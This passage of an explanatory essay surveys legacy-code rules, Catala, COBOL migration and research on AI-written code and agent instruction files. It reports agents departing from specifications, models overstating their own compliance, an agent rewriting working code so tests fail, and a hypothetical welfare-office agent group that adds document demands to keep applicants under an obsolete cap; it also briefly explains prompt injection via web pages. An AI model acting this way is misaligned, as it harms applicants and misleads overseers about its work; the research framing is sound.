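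Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a home. Its first paragraph lets people exclude this profit from their taxable income if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the exclusion to $250,000. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another extends the higher limit to some widows and widowers who sell within two years of their spouse's death.

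Suppose a widow sells her home eighteen months after her husband's death and makes a profit of $400,000. Under the general limit, $150,000 would be taxable, but if the couple met the conditions just before his death, the exception applies and she owes no tax on the sale. In Catala, the programmer copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes the matching code directly beneath it. The code under the paragraph about widows is marked as an exception that overrides the general limit. This works because Catala uses *prioritized default logic*, in which a rule holds unless an exception of higher priority applies.

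The welfare office's rule might look like this in simplified form:

`LAW: The office pays the allowance if monthly income is below 1,000.`
`CODE: pay allowance if income < 1000`

`LAW: For a household with a child, the limit is 1,200.`
`CODE: exception, if there is a child: pay allowance if income < 1200`

A lawyer can check each pair without following the whole program, and when the legislature changes a paragraph, the programmer knows where to look. That is a large gain at the second level. The team says that coding the rules this way also helped it find an error in the official implementation of French family benefits.

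Pairing code with the statute doesn't guarantee that they agree. In his slides, Merigoux introduces section 121 with informal code that requires "> 2 years" of ownership, directly above a quotation from the statute that reads "2 years or more". Someone who had owned her home for exactly two years would qualify under the law but fail under the code. This is only a teaching example, and the Catala version a few slides later uses "at least". But it shows that a person can easily make this mistake even with the law on the same page, and that a reader can quickly catch it there.

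The Catala version requires at least 730 days, although two years that include a 29 February have 731. A US Treasury regulation accepts 730 days for this purpose, so the number has a legal basis, but that basis isn't in the paragraph beside the code. A reader who had only that paragraph and the code could reasonably take the number for a programmer's approximation.

### Making a choice visible

Someone born on 29 February 2008 turns eighteen in 2026, which has no 29 February, so a program has to move her birthday to 28 February or 1 March. If a benefit depends on a person's age at the end of the month, the one-day difference could be worth a month's payment. In most programming languages the date is moved automatically, and a programmer may never find out that there was a choice.

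*Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala's developers dealt with this. By default, the program stops with an error whenever a calculation would have to round a date, so someone has to choose a rounding direction and write it down. The developers applied the method to the French housing program, where three articles of law compare an applicant's age with a fixed number. This is one of the few tools in the literature designed to catch unnoticed choices. It covers only dates, so a blank income box would still need its own safeguard.

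Tests can reveal other choices. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs by *concolic execution*, which means running a program on specific values while recording the conditions that determine its path. If the tool ran the welfare program with an income of 500, it would record that the condition "below 1,000" was true. It would then find a value that makes the condition false, such as 1,000, and run the program again. Repeating this produces cases that a person might not think of, like the student teams' debtors with two kinds of debt. The largest program in the evaluation was the French housing calculation, which by then had 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. A lawyer still has to decide whether each answer is right, because the tool generates cases but does not determine what the law requires in them.

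### How much of the rationale survives

Very little of this concerns why anyone chose a rule. Section 121 gives the figure of $250,000 without explaining it, and copying the section into a Catala file adds no explanation. Merigoux and colleagues report that lawyers and programmers who worked together better understood what the legislature had intended. But that understanding came from their discussions and would be lost unless somebody wrote it into the file.

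European administrations have to give reasons for their decisions, by naming the legal basis and explaining how the facts bear on it. Catala is well suited to the first part, since it keeps each calculation next to a legal provision. But Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) warn in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that laws written directly in a formal language may lack an explicit justification and be incomprehensible to anyone without training. Even an apparently clear term can be hard to code. Their example is an EU rule on truck drivers' hours, where courts in several countries have had to settle disputes about times calculated by a recording device in the vehicle.

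Third Order's *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn’t write the rules* recommends publishing machine-readable rules alongside legal texts, but argues against making them the source of the law's meaning. One practical reason to agree is that people can find errors in the code by comparing it with the legal text, a check an agency would lose if it treated the code as the official version.

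### Using AI to read and replace COBOL

Rebuilding a single French calculation took weeks of expert work, and most agencies have far more code than that. Language models are an obvious tool to try, because they can read millions of lines in programming languages that few employees still know.

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, planned to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL. The agency pays more than a trillion dollars to over 70 million people and has more than 60 million lines of COBOL. *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail*, an article carried by The Jackpot, criticized the plan. The current and former federal technologists who wrote it accepted that AI can translate code line by line, but thought the hard part is untangling decades of legislated rules and small decisions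 that programmers made to get things working. Hardly any of this was written down. "People are essentially the documentation", they wrote, citing an employee with more than fifty years' service who is the only person able to confirm how something should work. DOGE was offering such people early retirement at the same time.

The technologists opposed DOGE and were writing about a plan, so their article is a prediction of failure rather than a report of one. But they had done this kind of work themselves, and their technical argument is worth taking seriously. One of their warnings is that translating the code can change its arithmetic. COBOL normally stores money as decimal digits and drops any that don't fit, unless the programmer asks for rounding. Suppose a payment of $1,003 rises by 2.5%, to $1,028.075. A program that drops the last digit pays $1,028.07, and a translation that rounds to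 the nearest cent pays $1,028.08. If that happened to every monthly payment for 70 million people, the extra cents would total $8.4 million a year.

They propose running the old and new systems on the same cases and correcting the new one until the results match exactly. They think this could take hundreds of thousands of tests and that testing would take longer than moving the code. This is sound advice for an agency that must not miss a payment, but it recovers only what the old program does. A new welfare program that passed every such test would still pay people who left the income box blank. The tests would catch this only if they also compared the program with the law. The old and new results would then differ both where the translation was wrong and where the translators had corrected mistakes in the old system.

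### What an accuracy score can hide

The same distinction matters when a language model extracts rules from old code and lists them in plain English. Explicit conditions are the easiest to find. Implicit rules, such as how the code treats a blank box, are harder to find, and they are the ones the organization is most likely to have forgotten.

Any evaluation that reports a single score could conceal a model's failure to recover implicit rules. Suppose a program contains 80 explicit rules and 20 implicit ones. A model lists 88 rules, of which 78 are correct explicit rules, 6 are correct implicit rules and 4 are not in the program at all. About 95% of the listed rules are right, and the list covers 84% of the rules in the program, but it omits 14 of the 20 implicit rules. An office that replaced its software using this list would lose most of its unrecorded behaviour, and the four invented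 rules would look as official as the others.

In the other direction, experiments suggest that language models can feasibly draft program code from a statute, though the drafts can still contain unnoticed choices. The date errors that Catala raises would stop a program whether a person or a model had written it, which is a good argument for building such checks into the language instead of relying on the author's care.

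### The system that "taught itself" the rules

Some agencies have used neither the old code nor the statute to recover their rules. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a state agency that said its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a huge backlog of claims in a month.

Clearing the backlog shows that the system is fast, but whether it learned the rules depends on what it learned from. If it learned from past decisions, it could have learned whatever the old software and the caseworkers did, including their mistakes. Suppose 200 of the welfare office's 10,000 old decisions were payments to people who left the income box blank and earned too much to qualify. A system that reproduced all 10,000 decisions would match the record perfectly and repeat those 200 mistakes. It might also be harder to correct than the original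 program, since there may be no line of code about blank boxes to edit.

Past decisions can be unreliable examples to learn from. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures showing that in 2023, nearly half of the refusals of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice. Some of those refusals may have been correct except for the notice letter, so the share of wrong outcomes is probably lower. Even so, an automated system could make many mistakes and still do better than the existing process.

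Ho and colleagues do not oppose the use of AI, but they argue that agencies must measure whether people or machines are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of benefits. Adopting a system without measuring this, they argue, probably violates the constitutional right to due process. They say such measurement is feasible because the US tax service has long evaluated its telephone help line, including the parts that machines now handle. The useful test for a system that is supposed to apply the eligibility rules would be a set of cases that lawyers had decided from the law, including cases the old software was known to get wrong.

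A confident answer may still be incorrect. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to a news report that Ho and colleagues cite. People could catch the error because the law is published. Errors about the reasons behind old code can be harder to catch because those reasons are often unpublished.

### When a plausible reason is a guess

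An AI's explanation of why a line of old code exists can be clear and still be wrong, because identical lines can have different origins. Suppose a hundred offices have programs that contain the line `if income < 1000`. In 40 offices the board voted for the limit, in 35 a programmer interpreted a vaguer policy, in 15 it was a workaround for a technical limit, and in 10 somebody forgot to remove a test value.

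A reader who has only that line has the same evidence in every office. Her best strategy is to say each time that the board chose the figure, and she will be right in 40 cases out of 100. A language model given only that line can do no better, however large it is. In general, when the line is the only evidence, the expected share of correct answers can't exceed the probability of the most likely origin.

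Real programs usually contain more clues than this. A comment may mention a board meeting, a variable may be named `testLimit`, or three-digit fields elsewhere in the code may suggest a workaround. A model that finds these clues can beat 40%, and it may well find them faster than a person. It can do better still with dated minutes, old e-mails and earlier versions of the program. Its explanation is then about as reliable as the document it relies on, so a reader should ask to see that document.

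The methods reach the three levels unevenly:

| Method | What the code does | Which law or policy it answers to | Why someone chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the old program on test cases | Yes, for the cases tried | No | No |
| Rebuilding the calculation from the law | Only where forms or results reveal it | Yes, if the law itself is free of errors | Rarely |
| Interviewing officials | In part | Often | Sometimes, if they took part or heard from someone who did |
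| Writing new code in Catala | Yes | Yes, for the provisions beside the code | Only if someone records it |
| Asking a language model about the code alone | A draft that tests can check | A guess, unless the code cites a source | A guess, unless the code states a reason |
| Giving the model dated records as well | A draft that tests can check | Yes, if the records identify it | Yes, if the records state it and someone checks them |

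A fair test of AI explanations would use programs whose authors recorded their reasons when they wrote the code. Researchers would remove those records, ask a model why each rule was there, and compare its answers with the records. They should include some rules that began as accidents or whose origin nobody knows, and count "the code does not show this" as correct wherever it is true. A model that always gave a reason would do badly on those rules.

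A wrong reason can do substantial harm. Suppose the welfare office updates its limit using a model's explanation of the old figure. The code fits two explanations perfectly, one based on a share of the average wage and the other on the cost of rent and food. Someone who earns 2,500 a month would get the allowance if the model gave the first explanation, but not if it gave the second.

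## Studies of AI-written code: who decides, who understands it and how long it stays

Google reports that AI produces 75% of its new code. Microsoft puts the AI-written share of its codebase at close to 30%, and Meta wants agents to handle half of its development by late 2026. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) collects these figures along with a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, 67% of whom claimed that agents write over half of their organization's weekly code. Google and Microsoft have an interest in high figures because they sell AI coding tools, and Google's share of new code isn't comparable with Microsoft's share of all its code. Still, models almost certainly now write many of the conditions, defaults and limits in new software.

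### How a model fills the gaps in a request

People who ask a model for a program rarely specify everything it has to do, so the model fills in the rest. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) calls an addition an *implicit assumption* if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but changed the code's behavior for at least one input. These assumptions are similar to the choices human programmers make without noticing, although Wu's definition does not depend on whether anyone noticed.

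In one of Wu's examples, someone asks a model for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. A typical result is a program of fewer than a dozen lines that protects passwords with a weak method (MD5), issues tokens that never expire, and stops with a bare error after three failed attempts. The request mentioned none of this. If an organization uses the program, its users get three attempts because that limit came from the model.

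Wu collected 180 ambiguous programming tasks and counted 676 assumptions in the resulting code, an average of about 3.8 per task and at least two in every task. The code contained an assumption about its input in 86% of the tasks and an unrequested decision about how to handle errors in 81%. The welfare office's blank income box could lead to both. The average would probably be lower for everyday requests, since Wu deliberately chose vague ones.

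A model could ask before it decides, but earlier research that Wu cites found that models usually write the code without asking. Users may prefer this, because a developer who had to answer four questions about every small function would soon switch them off. Even *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents clarify a client's incomplete requirements, tells the agent at the coding stage to "choose a reasonable implementation" for details that nobody specified.

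A model could also make the decisions and then list them. Wu's system makes the model list its assumptions next to the code, so that a developer can reverse one and regenerate only the lines it affects. The lists are far from complete. The best openly available models scored 0.66 out of 1 on a strict measure that counts both missed and invented assumptions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes an assistant that prompts the programmer to make the decisions and links each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. This would preserve part of the rationale but slow people down.

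Agents sometimes volunteer such information. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study by the startup Amplifying, looked at 16 cases in which Anthropic's model Fable had written its own cache, a temporary store for data that a program needs often. The study reports that all 16 came with a written note naming the standard product that could replace the cache. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents report their choices in ordinary work, or how often developers read the reports.

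Sometimes the request does specify what to do, and the agent departs from it anyway. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a pattern in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent's working notes may contain that reason, but a later reader who has only the code will not find it.

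### One default in a thousand offices

If models fill gaps, it matters whether they all fill them the same way. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four agents, two using Anthropic's models and two using OpenAI's, the same job in a small task-management program. The researchers left six choices open, such as whether to return a task's identifier as a number or as text, and accepted either answer as correct. When the program contained no similar code to imitate, all four agents most often picked the same option for each choice, and they picked that option in 359 of 360 runs.

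Zhu and colleagues point out that each favourite was the most direct way to code the required behaviour. The choices were also technical, and most users would never notice them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models would agree on how to treat a blank income box, where no answer is obviously the most direct.

Agreement is weaker on larger tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares which of 500 programming problems 19 agents solved. Agents built on the same model agreed on 85% to 93% of the problems, even when the surrounding software differed. Agents with the same surrounding software but different models agreed on 47% to 88%. The figures don't cover how the agents solved the problems, but they suggest that organizations using the same model have more in common than organizations using the same brand of coding tool.

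Amplifying's studies examine which products coding agents choose. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 2,430 open-ended questions to Anthropic's coding agent without naming any tool. Its most common answer was to write custom code, which appeared in 12 of 20 categories. For instance, when asked for a way to switch features on for some users, it built one with percentage settings instead of recommending a product. When Fable named a payment service, it always named Stripe. Amplifying argues that as more developers leave these decisions to an agent, one model's choices become standard in many projects. That argument is partly a pitch to companies that want agents to pick their tools. Fable's most frequent choice also changed with the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories, so a shared model does not produce identical software everywhere.

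Suppose 1,000 welfare offices need a program, and none specifies how to treat a blank income box. If 1,000 programmers decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of choosing a treatment the office would reject, about 300 offices get a bad rule. If every office uses the same model, and it always applies the same default, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 get a bad rule and a 70% chance that none does. The expected number of bad rules is 300 in both cases, but with a shared model, one unnoticed choice can affect every office.

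A shared mistake is also harder to find by comparing offices. An auditor who sees that one office pays people with blank boxes and the next refuses them will realize somebody made a choice. If all the offices do the same thing, it looks like the normal way to run an allowance. Once someone finds the mistake, she can search for it everywhere, as the federal government did with the household test in Medicaid. But correcting the model would change only the programs it writes afterward.

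A second agent may not be much help as a reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. Agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Telling an agent only that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but starting afresh without that information did not. Agents worked almost as well from verified AI code as from human code, so the problem was checking the code rather than building on a model's work.

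### Old code as an instruction

Most programming work changes an existing program, which gives an agent code to copy. In another part of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues restored the missing code but wrote it in the opposite way to the agents' usual choices. The agents then followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, partly because they had been told to respect the program's conventions, as contributors to real projects often are. In four real open-source programs, the agents handled errors the same way as the nearby code in all 945 working results that the researchers could classify.

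The agents' choice depended mainly on where the examples were. They adopted the less favoured version 96% of the time when three files dealing with the same kind of record used it, but only 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a neighbouring kind of record. With one OpenAI model, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15.

An agent that adds a disability supplement to the welfare office's eligibility program will therefore probably treat blank boxes the same way the old code nearby does. It can't tell from the code whether the board chose that treatment or it was a programming language's default. The accidental treatment is then in two places, and the next agent has two examples to follow.

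A written rule can prevent this, but to write it, somebody has to know that there is a choice to make. When Zhu and colleagues stated the choice they wanted and said that it took priority over existing code, the agents complied and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs. When given only a sample of the desired code, the agents did so in 38 of 60 runs, and with no guidance they never did.

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that models followed rules less reliably when the rules opposed their usual methods. In more than 830 runs with 11 models, the models met over 99% of conventional requirements, such as using a common programming language. Requirements that opposed their usual methods failed at rates of 10% to 100%, mostly in web page styling, and at about 8% elsewhere. These results may differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because Tang's rules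 often forbade a familiar technique, while Zhu's team asked for a one-line alternative. The models also overestimated their own compliance, so an office that gives an agent a rule about blank boxes can test it more reliably by submitting a form with a blank box than by asking the agent.

### What developers know about code they accepted

Naur thought that programmers come to understand a program by building it. If he was right, people who have a model write a program should understand it less well, even on the day they accept it.

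*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Right after the students submitted their code, the researchers asked each of them to recall a line from it. Twenty-two of the students without AI (85%) recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of those with it (48%). In a later test, one student without AI and 12 with it could not recall any line. The students with AI may have remembered less because they spent less time with the code. On one task they worked for 5.9 minutes on average, while the others worked for 11.4. Someone can understand a program without remembering its wording, but the students without AI also did better on the retention quiz as a whole.

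In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025), participants changed unfamiliar legacy code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot significantly improved their performance without a matching improvement in their understanding of the code. After writing, participants who understood more went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. Checking may build understanding, or people who already understand a program may know where to look.

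AI help does not seem to hurt people trying to read a program. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants answered four questions about code and scored 3.22 with AI and 3.23 without it. The questions were easy enough that most scores were near the maximum, so the experiment could have missed a benefit on harder code. Together, these results fit the idea that people lose understanding because they skip work they would otherwise have done, not simply because AI is available. But the results come from short sessions, and the participants did not have to work with the code for years.

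Surveys of people who use these tools also find gaps in their understanding of the code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93.1% of 116 respondents had at some point let AI solve a problem that they then did not understand. Only 25.0% reported reading every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all had accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported this less often. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. One practitioner had used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did but not how its code worked.

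However, 21.2% of the answers to the same survey's open question about benefits mentioned understanding code better. A newcomer to a thirty-year-old program may learn more from a model's explanation than from outdated documentation. These answers are self-reports, and nobody tested whether the respondents understood code better.

### How much of it a person reviews

A developer who didn't write the code could still learn it by reviewing it. On sites such as GitHub, contributors usually submit a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that someone can inspect before merging it into the program. In the summer of 2026, Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests by AI agents in projects it considered significant, and found that 54.5% had been merged without human review. People had reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's requests but only 44.4% of Claude Code's.

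*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Half of the merged requests from OpenAI's Codex were merged within 30 seconds of opening, compared with a median of 24 minutes for human requests. Thirty seconds is too short to read much code, but the developer may have already read it in the Codex chat window. About three quarters of the Codex requests were also in projects that no other user had marked as a favourite, and many of these projects were probably personal experiments.

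Reviews of human code are also a low standard for comparison. Only 21% of the human requests received any comment, and the agents' requests typically received even fewer comments. The records therefore give stronger support to the claim that much AI-written code enters programs without visible review than to the claim that people used to read all code.

Xia and Miller compared how often developers later changed AI-written and human-written lines across 177 projects. They found some evidence that skipping review leads to more changes to AI-written lines relative to human ones. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of a project's pull requests that nobody reviewed. However, projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways, such as having fewer experienced people.

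### How long the lines stay

GitClear, a company that analyses programming activity, gave an early reason to expect AI-written code to be short-lived. It studied about 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023 and reported that, as AI assistants spread, a growing share of code was reverted or updated within two weeks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) turned this into the "disposable code" hypothesis that projects merge an agent's code quickly and soon rewrite or delete it.

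The study covered 648,959 lines from 215 open-source projects and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. Overall, the agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate, but the rates did not differ in the first two weeks, the period GitClear measures. Code from Copilot and Codex accounted for the longer survival, while code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, lasted about as long as human code.

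This result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The later changes affect 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers gave every line equal weight, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

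Other studies reached different answers. Popescu and colleagues compared 1,560 first contributions from each of five agents with the same number from people. After three days, one week and three weeks, the human contributions were slightly more likely to be completely unchanged. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) report that the median time to removal was 3 days for functions and classes (larger units of code) added by agents, and 34 days for those added by people. These medians cover only code that was removed, so they don't show how much remained.

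Xia and Miller followed code written by AI agents and by people in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. The agents' lines were changed or deleted at an 11% higher rate than the human ones, but the margin of error ran from 15% lower to 45% higher. The difference was clearer for bug fixes, which changed the agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Agents made nearly half of all changes to the agents' lines, though people made far more changes overall.

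To find out why such studies disagree, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same set of lines in 88 ways. For Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise closely, the method changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only three did, no more than expected by chance. They also applied the methods of five published studies to these lines, and changing a single decision was enough to change each result. Even the extra corrections that Xia and Miller found depended on how bug fixes are identified.

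None of these studies follows code for much longer than a year. In the typical open-source project in *Software evolution*, half of the lines lasted more than two years, and on the paper's curve about 10% would last 24 years. About 15% of agents' lines would last that long if the 17% lower rate in *Will It Survive?* continued, and about 8% if Xia and Miller's 11% higher rate did. AI-written code would not be disposable in either case. But there is no good reason to assume either rate will continue, and the first lines in these studies will not be 24 years old until about 2049.

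### Cheap rewriting and unread code

AI could plausibly make old rules rarer. Organizations keep strange code partly because replacing it costs more than keeping it. If an agent can write a new eligibility program in an afternoon, the office has less reason to patch the old one, and people have less time to come to rely on accidental rules. Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again would become practical.

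This argument leaves out the risk of a costly breakdown. In the welfare office's figures, that risk is the main reason correcting the blank boxes took 14 years to pay for itself after everyone who knew the system had left. If an agent cuts the cost of investigating from 20,000 to 1,000, the correction still takes about ten years to pay for itself. Cheap code helps much more if the agent also makes a breakdown less likely, for example by finding the monthly report that relies on the zeros.

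The survival studies hardly test the argument that agents shorten the life of code, because they compare AI-written lines with human-written ones in the same project. An agent can rewrite both equally easily, so both could be replaced sooner and still last as long as each other. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare whole projects before and after they adopted agents. GitClear's figures come closer to that, but they cover only two weeks of each line's life and a period before agents were common.

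Others expect AI to make code more opaque. Xia and Miller argue that people used to write code no faster than they could understand it, and that agents have removed this limit on writing but not on review. Suppose a team can carefully read 2,000 lines a week and its agents write 8,000. After a year, the program contains up to 312,000 lines that no person has read. The office lacks knowledge of those lines even if nobody leaves, so their truck factor is zero from the start.

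The memory tests, the surveys and the missing reviews all support this expectation to some degree, but Xia and Miller did not directly measure the gap between writing and reading. No study seems to have asked an organization's staff to explain a rule that a model wrote years earlier. Machines may also understand AI-written code that people find opaque, since agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions* could build on verified AI code about as well as on human code.

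If code is rewritten often, both expectations could come true, with lines lasting a few months and rules much longer. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested would copy a nearby convention into new code regardless of its purpose. Other rules would disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks, but it missed an optional setting that removed energy from a list of consumption types and a rule that stopped users from deleting certain codes. The case study recommends stating important restrictions explicitly instead of leaving an agent to infer them, but an organization can do this only for the restrictions it still knows about.

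## Groups of AI agents: tools and instructions that outlast the agents that wrote them

An AI agent works from its *context*, the text that the model receives at each step, which includes the request, the files the agent has opened and its own notes so far. Each session starts with a new context, even if it runs on the same model. An *AI collective* is a group of agents that divide work and share files, tools or messages. Its members may therefore come and go several times a day, and what they learned is lost unless somebody saves it.

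*Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the saved files to a computer's hard drive and the context to its working memory. It says that an agent's behavior depends largely on which files reach its context, and that agents can rewrite those files. Several kinds of saved material could affect the next agent that works for the welfare office.

| What remains | What it is | A possible effect in the welfare office |
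|---|---|---|
| Harness | The ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits | The next agent can open applications but not bank records |
| Instruction file | A text file that agents read before they start work on a project | It treats a blank income box as a missing answer |
| Skill library | Stored programs or procedures that agents can reuse | It converts weekly pay to monthly pay the way an earlier agent did |
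| Tests | Programs that check other programs | It cannot finish a change that pays someone who earns 1,001 |
| Notes and logs | Records of earlier sessions | It can find out why a rule exists, if it looks |

All of this stays in place when the office replaces the model. The logs could preserve more of the rationale than a human office usually does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event of a session outside the model's context, so that a new harness can resume after the old one crashes. But an agent won't search for a rule's history unless it suspects there is one, and it can't read thousands of old sessions before every task.

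### From a temporary limit to a standing goal

Suppose the welfare office uses a group of AI agents in which one plans the day's work, several decide applications and another checks the results. About 260 people qualify for the allowance each day. In March the office's bank develops a fault and rejects every payment after the first 200.

1. An agent sends 260 payments and 60 of them fail. The bank's error message gives the cause and a repair date two weeks away.
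2. The agent adds a line to the instruction file: "Approve no more than 200 applications a day." The payments now go through.
3. The session ends. The error message stays in a log that nobody opens, while the harness loads the new line every morning.
4. The bank repairs the fault. The agents don't find out, because they never send the 201st payment that would now succeed.
5. Another agent writes a reusable procedure that sorts applications and stops at 200. A third adds a test that fails if the daily total is higher.
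6. After 60 working days, 3,600 people are waiting, and an official asks the planning agent to shorten the queue. The agent takes the limit for office policy. It starts asking applicants for extra documents, so that fewer of them complete their applications.

In March the limit was a way to get payments through, and the office could have dropped it once it stopped helping. By the last step, the agents are inventing new ways to stay within the limit, so they are treating it as a goal, though nobody with authority in the office ever adopted it as one. The instruction file doesn't mention that the bank was broken, the one fact that would have led a later agent to question the limit.

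### Why instruction files grow

The example depends on a rule staying in the file after its reason has gone. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for this in the histories of 1,867 software projects, following 247,694 instructions. CLAUDE.md is the instruction file that Anthropic's coding agent reads, and many other tools read a similar file called AGENTS.md. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39.

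People mostly removed instructions in bulk. Changes that cut at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of the instructions removed. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, the median number of instructions fell by 73.1%, then grew faster than before.

The chance that someone would delete an instruction also fell with age, as it does for lines of code, and halved about every three changes to the file. If the chance starts at 6%, the chances at all later changes add up to about 30%, however long the project lasts, and roughly 74% of instructions are never deleted individually. Chakrabarti's own estimate is 74.5%. If people keep adding instructions at a steady rate, a file like this grows until somebody rewrites it.

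He attributes the pattern to lost reasons, and only 0.9% of the instructions came with a reason. If two instructions guard against the same failure, removing either one seems harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. Someone might therefore have to test all 2³⁹ combinations (about 550 billion) to be sure which of 39 instructions are unnecessary. Someone who knows why each instruction is there can skip most of that work.

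The risk of deletion could also fall with age because fragile instructions are deleted first, leaving the sturdier ones. This explanation remained possible for old lines of code. Chakrabarti tested a standard model of it, which fitted his data worse than a constant risk did. He also found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. The evidence is still indirect because he could not observe what anyone remembered.

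He therefore ran an experiment in which he hid the requirements of some writing tasks, such as the number of paragraphs, and had a model reconstruct them as a list of instructions from reports of what had failed. After 51 rounds, lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the original instructions. When the model could add a comment explaining why it had added each instruction, the lists were only 1.4% longer. Both versions met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments shortened the lists but didn't make them work better. In a smaller comparison of three models without comments, the strongest accumulated the most surplus instructions, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

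Other studies also found that people add more to instruction files than they remove. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that most files change through small additions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) counted 383 additions and 149 deletions of sections about tools and agent settings. It also found that the main author's share of a file averaged between 88.5% and 96.2%, depending on the format. If that person leaves, there may be nobody to ask about a strange instruction.

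### Outdated instructions that agents still follow

An unnecessary instruction does little harm if agents ignore it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) tested this at ETH Zurich by giving four coding agents the same tasks with and without instruction files. They used 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written such files.

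Instruction files written by a model lowered the agents' success rate by 0.5 and 2 percentage points in the two sets of tasks, and files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files also increased costs by 20% and 23%. The agents generally followed the instructions. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. An instruction can therefore control how agents work for a long time without visibly affecting whether they succeed, so people have little reason to review it.

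Many of these files are out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 projects, 23.0% of which had instructions referring to code that no longer existed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of company projects in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since their first version. Any statement in such a file can become false, even though the file doesn't grow.

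Xu and Wu built 40 small programs in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require the "print" command for status messages in a program that had moved to a logging system. They then asked two agents to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices between the two conventions.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict between the instruction file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the program then failed its tests. Zhu and colleagues had found that agents copy nearby code unless told otherwise, so agents evidently give written instructions more weight than existing code.

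Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, because otherwise an attacker could take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. This protection also gives an old description of the code more authority than the code itself.

An instruction file looks more like the welfare office's memo than its program, because a reader has to apply it. Claude Code reported the mismatch and applied the rule anyway, whereas a clerk might have asked a supervisor. But the runs were unattended, so Claude Code had nobody to ask until it had finished.

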